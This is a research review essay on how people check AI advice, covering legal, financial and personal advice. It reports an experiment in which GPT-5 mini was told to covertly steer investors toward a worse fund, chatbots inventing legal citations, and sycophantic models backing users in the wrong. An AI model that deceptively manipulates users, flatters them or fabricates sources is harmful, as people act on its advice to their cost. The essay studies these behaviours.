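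Schneiders and colleagues can't say why people preferred the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read. They scored 72 on a difficulty index where 60 already counts as very difficult, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. Clear writing therefore doesn't seem to explain the preference, though it may explain why readers of the medical answers liked GPT-3, which wrote more clearly than busy doctors. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complexity for quality. The lawyers also hedged more. One of them set out a possible defence for a tenant with a dog and called it "a hard argument to make", which is useful to know but doesn't give a reader confidence to act.

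### People with a real legal problem

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to study actual checking. The researchers collected posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in three legal forums (r/legaladvice, r/LegalAdviceUK and r/Ask_Lawyers) and three technology forums (r/ChatGPT, r/ClaudeAI and r/OpenAI). A search for words such as "lawyer" and "court" gave 10,289 candidate posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, flagged those in which someone described using AI for a real legal matter. Two of the researchers then read the flagged posts and kept only first-person accounts of the writer's own case. Removing duplicates left 153 accounts with 5,341 comments and replies, which the researchers call reactions.

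The researchers coded each account for the area of law, what the AI did, how the user checked its work and the outcome. Debt and consumer disputes were the most common subject, followed by family matters and housing. In 77% of the accounts, people used AI to draft a letter or document, and in about 40% they used it for legal research.

Two of the codes concern checking. Owens and colleagues recorded "independent verification" if the user compared the advice with another chatbot's, looked it up in an authoritative source or asked a professional. They recorded a community check if the user showed the AI's advice to the forum and invited comments that could still affect what the user did next. A post made after the court hearing to ask what people thought did not count as a community check.

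Gemini excluded bots, spam and moderators' notices, then gave each of the remaining 4,993 human comments one of ten labels, such as "supportive", "skeptical" or "substantive discussion". Two doctoral researchers in law separately labelled a sample of 89 comments. Their agreement with each other, after allowing for chance, was 0.66 out of 1, and Gemini's agreement with the labels they settled on was 0.74. Gemini's labels are therefore good enough for comparing forums, but not for judging any single comment.

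Users reported independent verification in 17.3% of the accounts. (This is probably 27 of the 156 accounts collected before duplicates were removed, rather than a share of the remaining 153, but the difference is trivial.) In fifteen accounts, users asked several chatbots the same question, and one user made them "argue with each other". So more than half of the users who reported verification did it at least partly by asking another AI. Comparing chatbots can expose an error that only one of them makes, but not an error they share.

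In 30 of the 153 accounts (19.6%), the user put the AI's advice to the forum in time to affect the decision. Owens and colleagues call this "distributed counsel", in which the AI drafts, the user decides and the forum comments. Some of these users may also have verified the advice independently, so at least 96 accounts mention neither kind of check.

The true rate of checking is probably higher than the reported one, because people have little reason to mention their checks. Someone who writes about a letter to her landlord, for example, may not say that she read it to her sister first. The 19.6% share who asked a forum is too high, because everyone in the sample posts on Reddit and is therefore far more likely than other people to ask for help there. That figure can't be used to estimate how many laypeople take AI advice to a forum.

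Owens and colleagues conclude that most users acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's and sounded reassuring. The accounts are consistent with this, and in 18 of them the writer describes the AI as a source of emotional support. But when a writer doesn't mention checking the advice, it's unclear why they trusted it. Some may have had good reasons, such as a familiar form or little money at stake.

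### What the forums said

A forum's usefulness for checking legal advice depends partly on whether anyone there discusses the law. The next table shows how Gemini labelled the comments. The totals in the first row are calculated from the counts and percentages that Owens and colleagues report.

| | Legal forums | Technology forums |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by humans | about 267 | about 4,726 |
| Substantive discussion | 65.9% | 11.3% |
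| Supportive | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| Sceptical | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Doubting that the post is genuine | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Off topic | 9.7% | 33.0% |

Owens and colleagues report that two thirds of comments in legal forums dealt with the substance of the problem, compared with about one in nine in technology forums. Posts in legal forums drew only 2.5 reactions on average, while posts in technology forums drew 38.4. Owens and colleagues infer that careful legal discussion happens where few people see it.

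The averages of 2.5 reactions per legal post and 38.4 per technology post can't both be right for 153 posts. If the legal average is right, the 267 legal comments came from about 107 posts, which leaves 46 technology posts with about 100 comments each. If the technology average is right, the 4,726 technology comments came from about 123 posts, which leaves 30 legal posts with about nine comments each. Technology posts drew more comments either way, about 40 times as many in the first case and about four times as many in the second.

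Although a smaller percentage of their comments were substantive, the technology forums produced more substantive legal comments in total (535, against 176 in the legal forums) because they were so much busier. Someone who posts in r/ChatGPT may get as many useful comments as someone who posts in r/legaladvice, but has to find them among jokes, digressions and arguments about whether the story is true.

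The 20 busiest posts attracted 82.5% of all reactions, leaving the other 133 with about seven each. If about one comment in seven on those posts is substantive, as it was across the whole sample, a typical user who asks Reddit to check a chatbot's advice gets one serious reply. That is closer to asking one stranger than to pooling many opinions.

The ratio of supportive to sceptical comments was 1.4 to 1 in technology forums and 0.15 to 1 in legal forums. The share of sceptical comments was almost the same in both, and the ratios differ because the legal forums produced only four supportive comments. The sceptical category may also miss some of the legal forums' criticism, since each comment got only one label and a comment explaining that the AI had misread a tenancy agreement could easily be labelled "substantive discussion".

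Across all six forums, the ratio of supportive to sceptical comments rose from 0.77 to 1 in 2023 to 1.83 to 1 in 2025–26. The AI's advice may have improved, which would lower the base rate of bad advice and make commenters right to object less. People may also have become used to AI and stopped looking for mistakes, which would lower the detection rate. Either change would raise the ratio, so it can't show whether commenters have become worse at catching bad advice. Many supportive comments may also express support for the poster rather than approval of the advice, such as "well done for standing up to your landlord".

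In the technology forums, 381 comments questioned whether the post was genuine, but only one did in the legal forums. Commenters have good reason to be suspicious, since some posts may be advertising AI products. But the time they spend judging whether a post is genuine is time they don't spend checking its legal advice, and readers who try to tell a chatbot from a lawyer have much the same problem.

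The people who reply are not all peers. Gemini labelled 77 comments as written from the perspective of a lawyer or other professional, and lawyers may have written some of the others. If the legal forums do catch more errors, it may be because users there are more likely to reach a professional, which would be weak evidence of how well laypeople check.

The study's largest gap is that Owens and colleagues coded whether a comment was supportive, sceptical or substantive, but not whether it was correct. Even a long, serious reply can be based on the wrong country's law. They also don't report how many of the 30 users who asked in time changed their plans. Unlike the online crowds that judge personal conflicts, legal forums deal with questions whose answers qualified people could grade. If lawyers graded both the AI's advice and the replies to it, researchers could calculate a forum's detection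 rate and false alarm rate.

Results are a poor substitute for such grades. Owens and colleagues report that, among the accounts with a clear result, favourable ones outnumbered adverse ones by about 20 to 1, but their breakdown by type of opponent puts the ratio at about 10 to 1. People like to post about winning, and nobody confirmed what they wrote. More importantly, bad legal advice can still lead to a good result. One landlord waived a fee a few minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. He may have checked the law first, but it seems more likely that he didn't want the trouble.

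Users reported a favourable result in 50% of disputes where the opponent had no lawyer and 26% where the opponent had one. Opponents with lawyers may have stronger cases or more money, but a lawyer is also much more likely to look up what the letter says.

### Invented citations and who caught them

Chatbots sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, with plausible names, dates and volume numbers. A reader can't tell from the text that such a case is fake, but anyone can search for it without legal training, so this is one of the legal errors that a friend has the best chance of catching. If neither the user nor a friend searches, the fake case may reach a judge, whose decision then records the error.

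Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often ChatGPT gets legal citations wrong. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default free versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

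The documents contained about 11 citations each on average. At a rate of 6.6%, roughly half of GPT-5.1's documents with that many citations would contain at least one invented citation if these were scattered at random. The real share is likely to be lower because invented citations probably cluster in certain documents. A friend who looks up one citation and finds it still leaves about ten unchecked in an average document.

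Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that a party had relied on invented content, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

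Most of these filings come from people representing themselves. They account for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) puts the share at 78% for Australia. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports 64% for a collection of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents. These shares don't prove that laypeople make the mistake more often than lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI.

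Judges and opponents have both caught errors in individual cases, but Charlotin's database doesn't record who noticed each one, so there is no count of how often each did. Oscar Brownfield, a worker who represented himself against a school district in Oklahoma, asked the court to punish the district's lawyers for making false claims. The lawyers then revealed that his own AI-assisted motion cited fictitious cases. They asked for $7,000 for their time, and the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

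In other cases, listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, judges noticed the errors. A Missouri appeals court wrote in 2024 that it suspected AI had generated a claimant's fake citations, and gave her "the benefit of the doubt" about her intentions. In a 2025 Israeli case, the judge pointed out problems in a written request from plaintiffs who had misquoted a real case.

The pattern is similar for lawyers' filings. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the errors. Opposing lawyers don't always object, even though they have good reason to. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the court noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief, and one of the judges then asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised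 them.

In one British tax case, the bad advice came from a friend. The taxpayer, who represented herself, gave the tribunal summaries of earlier decisions that supported her position. The tax authority searched for each decision by name and year, then checked several years before and after, and found none of them. The tribunal could not find them either. The woman accepted that AI might have generated the cases and said that a friend had given them to her, according to *Using an AI for legal research harbours risk of hallucinations* (2024), an account by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The friend's involvement may have made the cases look more trustworthy to her. Lee also notes that some of the British incidents involve material that an adviser prepared for someone who otherwise had no representation.

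These court records contain only the errors that got past everyone the user asked. If a friend looks up a case, fails to find it and persuades the user to delete it, the court never hears about it. The records therefore can't show how many people asked a friend, or what share of invented citations the friends caught. They also leave out invented cases that the judge and the opponent both missed. The UNC Law Library notes that its own count likewise includes only filings in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

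Liu and colleagues note that when the person filing doesn't check the citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that a California court awarded the law firm Arnold & Porter more than $66,000, the largest sanction in Charlotin's database against a person without a lawyer. The firm had asked for over $210,000 for looking up fake citations and responding to other bad-faith litigation.

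Most penalties are far milder. Of the 50 most recent decisions in an April 2026 copy of the database, 31 involved people representing themselves. In 23 of those 31, the court gave a warning or admonishment, or Charlotin lists no sanction. Courts dismissed two of the cases outright.

### Why a search can mislead

Friends can catch an invented case only if they think to check for one. Courts have found that people without lawyers are often unaware that AI can make up cases, according to Liu and colleagues, and their friends may be no better informed. Friends also need somewhere to search, and the databases lawyers use, Westlaw and Lexis, charge for access. An Indiana appeals court acknowledged that people representing themselves typically lack these tools but held them to the same standard as lawyers, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*.

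Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free, searchable collection of court opinions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the organisation's free tools for checking AI's legal work. However, CourtListener is incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on extracts from real legal briefs, and a direct lookup on CourtListener failed to find 132 of the genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as fake. A friend who searches CourtListener and finds nothing could easily draw the same conclusion. A failed search is much stronger evidence that a citation is fake in Canada, where a free national database covers nearly all recent decisions.

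A search can also make a fake case look real. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of them to his ruling. Westlaw and Lexis both copied the fake case's full text into their databases and took a few days to remove it. During that time, even a careful person with a paid subscription could have searched for the case and found it.

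Having AI look for errors helps only partly. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found 84% of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 76% of the passages it flagged, but it found only 63% of the errors. A user who gets a long list of warnings from such a tool still has to work out which are real.

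A cited case can also be real but not support the argument. In April 2026 a federal court in Florida warned a man who represented himself in a suit against a group of banks. Charlotin's entry lists three misrepresented cases and no invented ones. A friend who looked up the three cases before he filed would have found that they existed, and might well have told him the citations were fine.

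## Financial advice: a chatbot that recommends the worse of two funds

Financial advice is often hard to grade because the best choice depends on a person's goals and tolerance for risk. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering people two funds, one of which always left them with more money. A chatbot then promoted either the better fund or the worse one. Investors already had every number they needed to work out which fund was better, so they didn't have to look anything up, as they would to check a drug dose or a court case.

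### Why one fund is worse for everyone

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. They decided once how many units to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

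| Paid in each period | Left after fees in fund A | Left after fees in fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | (40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.58 | (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 32.98 | A |
| 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The table leaves out the index's gains and losses, which multiply both amounts equally. Someone who pays in 100 units therefore ends up with about 2% more in fund B whatever the market does. Economists call this strict dominance, and it makes fund B the better choice for this investor regardless of their attitude to risk. For someone who pays in 40 units, fund A dominates. The ranking switches at about 66.7 units, and investors could only choose whole numbers, so one fund was always better.

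### What the chatbot did to people's choices

The final sample had 3,700 people, recruited online in April and May 2026. Of these, 2,300 were investors and the rest played banks or advisers. Everyone received £2.50 for taking part and could earn a bonus.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had information about the fees and the amount invested. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests. In the experiment, they told it to "subtly steer" undecided investors towards one fund, chosen at random, and never to reveal this.

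Some investors used a chatbot presented as their bank's. They knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but they didn't know which fund would trigger it. Others exchanged messages with a layperson who earned £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund. These investors also knew that their adviser had a financial interest in their choice. A smaller, exploratory group talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers, on the same terms.

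| Source of advice | Investors | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 600 | 90% | 35% |
| Paid layperson | 600 | 80% | 49% |
| Paid professional | 200 | 82% | 38% |

Another 300 investors got no advice, and 64% of them chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If picking the other fund counts as an objection, investors objected to 34% of the chatbot's bad recommendations and 13% of its good ones.

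Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The warning may have been too vague to help, since investors who don't know which fund pays the bank can't tell whether a recommendation is self-serving. Lay advisers were less persuasive than the bank's chatbot, whichever fund they recommended. Professionals came closer to the chatbots in persuasiveness, but there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

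The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) calls the study "fully incentivised" because better decisions earned participants more, but the difference was tiny. At the index's average growth rate, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 units about 6 pence, and never cost anyone more than about 9 pence on average. People might check more carefully if their retirement savings were at stake.

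### How it argued, and who resisted

Most investors sent only one message. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini classify the arguments in each conversation, and two human reviewers agreed with 90% of its labels in a sample. The chatbots argued from fees in 91% of their conversations, and human advisers did so in 81% of theirs. Fees were the right subject, but each fund had one fee that was lower than the other fund's, so a chatbot could promote the worse fund by truthfully praising its lower fee. The chatbot's instructions also prohibited formulas and allowed a calculation only if the investor asked for a simple one.

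Human advisers more often used arguments that were easier to see through. They appealed to returns or performance in 59 of their 800 conversations, although both funds tracked the same index. The chatbots did so in 1 of 1,200.

These broad types of argument did not explain why the chatbots were more persuasive. GPT-5 mini also rated how persuasive each conversation was, giving the chatbots 6.2 out of 9 on average and the humans 4.7. In the simplest analysis, this difference accounted for most of the gap in success. Having a model rate advice it wrote is a little circular, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from another company, gave similar results.

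Greubel and colleagues looked at who resisted the bad advice, but did not separately analyse what resisters wrote. Among people who invested at least 67 units, about 48% chose the better fund against a chatbot's advice, compared with 16% to 19% of those who invested less. The larger investors also did much better than the others without advice, with 88% choosing the better fund, so bad chatbot advice still cut their success rate by about 40 percentage points.

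Scores on a four-question financial literacy test modestly predicted whether people resisted a chatbot's bad advice. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the better fund. Financial experience and self-rated mathematical ability showed no clear association with resistance. This matters for choosing whom to ask, because a user is more likely to know that a friend has invested for years than how the friend would score on a test.

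Investors were slightly less satisfied with bad advice, rating the neutral chatbot 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. So a friend who hears that the chatbot was "quite helpful" learns very little about whether it recommended the better fund.

### What a friend could add

Nobody in the experiment checked the chatbot's recommendation with a peer, so we have to infer the value of such a check. The investors without advice are a reasonable stand-in for a friend who sees the fees and the amount invested but not the chatbot's answer. The next table assumes that the friend chooses as those investors did and that 20% of the chatbot's recommendations are bad.

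| Amount the user invests | Chance that the friend picks the better fund | Risk that the advice is bad if the friend agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| All amounts together | 64% | 12% |
| 67 units or more | 88% | 3% |
| 66 units or less | 28% | 39% |

For larger investments, a friend's agreement is strong evidence. For smaller ones, it nearly doubles the risk, because the friend is likely to make the mistake that the bad advice recommends. Without advice, 88% of people investing larger amounts and 72% of those investing smaller amounts chose fund B. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for the lowest management fee, which resembles the annual charge that investors often compare. Choosing by that fee favours fund B whether or not it is the better fund.

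The two groups also differed in financial literacy and appetite for risk, and a user's friend may not resemble either group. But a 30-point gap remained across the main groups after the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, so the problem itself seems to have misled people.

A friend who calculated the fees would be far more useful than one who gave an opinion. With these particular fees, the friend can use a shortcut, dividing the fixed fee by the payment and adding the percentage fee. For a payment of 40 units, this gives 5% + 9% = 14% for fund A and 15% + 3% = 18% for fund B. The user can follow the calculation and see that the chatbot is wrong. Discussion helps most when somebody can demonstrate the answer like this.

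If a friend only said "I'd go for the other one", the investor might well still follow the chatbot. The share of investors who chose the better fund differed by 31 percentage points depending on which fund a lay adviser promoted, and by 53 to 55 points when the adviser was a chatbot. But a real friend usually earns no commission, which may make their advice more persuasive.

### Wrong decisions with ordinary chatbots

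Most chatbots aren't instructed to promote a particular fund, but their advice can still be costly. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann found that language models recommended portfolios with higher fees than a benchmark. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks*, telling the models "I don't want to pay management fees" helped only a little. A friend could spot the higher fees by looking up each fund's charges.

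Other faults are harder for a friend to see. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models in another study gave more cautious advice than professional advisers, which could cost investors up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had ordinary adults write prompts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated the results of following the answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that following the advice would generally leave people with more savings, but that after a job loss the AI recommended overly harsh spending cuts and didn't suggest using emergency savings. A friend might approve such advice because it sounds prudent.

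People can also make a bad decision after reading good guidance. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. The researchers asked 9,305 adults to choose an account for a saver who could put away £200 a month and wouldn't need the money for a year. Of those given ordinary written questions and answers, 49% chose the right one, a regular saver account. Among those given only a scripted chatbot, the share was 12 percentage points lower, even though the researchers had reviewed its AI-written answers for accuracy.

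About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot, but even among those who asked it at least one follow-up question, only 40% chose correctly. People who had been offered a chatbot were still more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. If one of them had asked a friend whether the chatbot's guidance was right, the friend could truthfully have said yes and missed the mistake. It would have been more useful for the friend to ask, "Which account are you opening, and why?"

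In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 participants played investors with set preferences and discussed stocks with a chatbot. A financial expert had scored how well each stock suited each investor. Participants preferred and trusted an extroverted chatbot more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a pleasant conversation can be a poor guide to the quality of an adviser.

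### The friends and relatives people ask about money

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* surveyed 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026. Among those who had used AI when shopping for a financial product, between 8% and 23% consulted friends or family before deciding, depending on the product, while 62% to 80% compared the AI's advice with other information. Mistakes may be hard to put right because there is no formal route for complaints about investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot, a fact only 40% of all consumers knew.

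Direct measurements of these friends' and relatives' financial literacy are hard to find. Balakina, Bäckman and colleagues (2026) surveyed investors for *Personal financial advice and portfolio quality* and found that those who usually advise others have more experience, larger portfolios and a higher opinion of their own financial ability. None of these measures tests knowledge. In the fund experiment, experience and self-rated mathematical ability did not predict resistance.

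Balakina and colleagues also studied customers of a German online bank who had recruited an acquaintance. The acquaintances tended to copy their recruiter's investments and held better diversified portfolios than other new investors. This is encouraging, but someone who recruits friends to a brokerage probably knows more about investing than the average friend.

In Greubel and colleagues' study, investors who received no advice answered an average of 3.5 out of four financial literacy questions correctly, yet more than a third chose the worse fund. The questions covered interest, inflation and diversification, but not how to combine two kinds of fee.

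A friend's involvement may also make people more likely to follow AI advice without improving the advice. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes experiments in which people were as likely to follow a romantic partner's investment advice when AI had assisted the partner as when it hadn't. They preferred both to advice from AI alone. If the partner just passes on what a chatbot recommended, the advice gains credibility even though the partner hasn't evaluated it.

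Working through a problem with a peer may be more useful than asking for a verdict. In *Peer Advice on Financial Decisions* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues, 2018), people valued investments with compound interest, then either discussed similar ones face to face with a randomly chosen partner or studied them alone. Discussion improved their later private decisions, including on problems the pair had not discussed, which suggests they had learned a principle rather than just copied an answer. People with weak skills gained more from partners who were also weak than from stronger ones, and similarly skilled partners seemed to discuss each problem in more depth. The study did not involve AI, so the pairs did not start with a confident recommendation that might have been wrong.

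## Personal advice: chatbots that side with the user and the judgment of outsiders

Personal disputes can't be settled by calculation, unlike the question of which of two funds costs less. Whether a man was right to refuse his brother a loan depends on what the brothers owe each other and on facts he may leave out when he describes the quarrel. How much bad advice researchers find on such questions varies greatly with the standard they choose.

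### What counts as bad advice

Professionals can grade personal advice, but they often disagree about it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. To build a filter for harmful replies, the researchers had clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors grade AI advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The graders' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the field, where 1 is perfect agreement.

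Advice can also be judged against a crowd's verdict. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. This gives researchers thousands of real conflicts, each with a judgment from laypeople. Below, unless otherwise stated, advice counts as bad if it sides with a user whom the crowd faulted.

Researchers can also ask people later how they feel. Those feelings matter, but a man may feel much better after cutting off a brother who did nothing wrong, and researchers don't ask for the brother's view. Asking about regret has the same weakness, and the regret studied isn't always about the advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI over five days, but they set out to study regret about disclosing personal information.

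### How often chatbots back users who were in the wrong

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when the user is wrong. Early tests measured whether chatbots agreed with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In personal advice, sycophancy can be subtler. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a chatbot that answers "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still takes their side.

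Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the crowd had faulted the writer. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested eight models in *Social Sycophancy* and found an average of 42%, with a range from 18% to 65%. They were deliberately cautious, counting a reply as faulting the writer if it acknowledged any wrongdoing by them. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". A human reader replied that parks don't provide bins because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home.

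The 2026 paper contrasts the models' 51% with 0% for humans, but the human figure is zero because the researchers chose posts where the crowd's overall verdict went against the writer. Individual readers may well have disagreed with that verdict, so a single friend could back the writer much more often. On 3,027 general advice questions, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher.

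The 51% also applies only to users who were in the wrong. If a quarter of the people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are in the wrong, the chatbot would wrongly side with the user in about 13% of these conversations. Nobody knows the true share of users who are in the wrong, and it may be higher or lower than among people who post on Reddit.

### Effects on apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being someone the Reddit crowd had faulted and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the crowd. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either backed or criticised them. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

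| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after support compared with criticism | Willingness to repair, after support compared with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

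The percentages imply that in the first experiment the average rating for being in the right was about 3.3 after a single critical reply and 5.3 after a single supportive one, which puts the two averages on opposite sides of the midpoint. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

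The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, about which they already had an opinion and knew much more than they typed. No crowd had judged those conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

All three experiments compared support with criticism, so they can't show whether support made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking their perspective. This suggests that criticism caused much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral"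 replies as approval, which could explain why the two studies differ. If people read friends' replies the same way, a friend who avoids giving an opinion may seem to agree.

### Whether users notice

Most participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't seem to have thought less of the chatbot for siding with them. They rated supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed, they found that support had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

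People can sometimes tell sycophantic advice from other advice when they can compare them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same AI (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

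Users seem to reject some poor advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But a chatbot that takes the user's side can give sensible reasons and leave out the other person's. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

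A chatbot's friendly manner seems to matter less than whether it takes the user's side. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warm replies had no more effect than neutral ones on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The best evidence on checking comes from factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, a browser extension recorded which websites 199 participants opened while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Some used a neutral chatbot, and others used one that added emojis and began with "Amazing question!". The warm manner did not significantly affect whether people checked other websites. It roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer, although their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower. This result is too weak to show that warmth makes people less careful, and it may not apply to family quarrels, where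 people can't look up the answer.

### Whether people follow the advice and feel better

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

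People didn't become noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% still followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. These are self-reports, so some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. People who had followed the advice reported a larger improvement in wellbeing than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. The difference may therefore reflect the kind of person who follows suggestions more than the quality of the suggestions.

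Following advice is overreliance only if the advice is wrong, and by the professionals' standard it rarely was. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter that blocked and replaced replies it flagged as harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies, the researchers judged 0.09% of all the AI's replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one of these.

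GPT-4o was also among the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The figures of 0.09% and 51% are so far apart partly because most participants in the UK trial weren't asking who was to blame for a quarrel, and partly because the standards differ. A chatbot that tells a man he was entitled to refuse his brother a loan breaks no professional guideline, even if most outsiders would think he had behaved badly. A user who hears that AI advice is "safe" could easily assume it is fair to everyone involved.

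### The friend who hears one side

None of these experiments had participants show the AI's reply to a friend. The nearest evidence comes from the experiment in which Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from another person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted replies more and rated them higher in quality when they thought a person had written them, but the label had no detectable effect on how much support or criticism influenced them.

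If a friend's words have the same effect, a friend who agrees with the chatbot could make the user more confident without adding any evidence. A friend who criticises the user could also be persuasive, but each participant saw only one reply, so the experiment can't show whether a friend's criticism still persuades users after a chatbot has taken their side.

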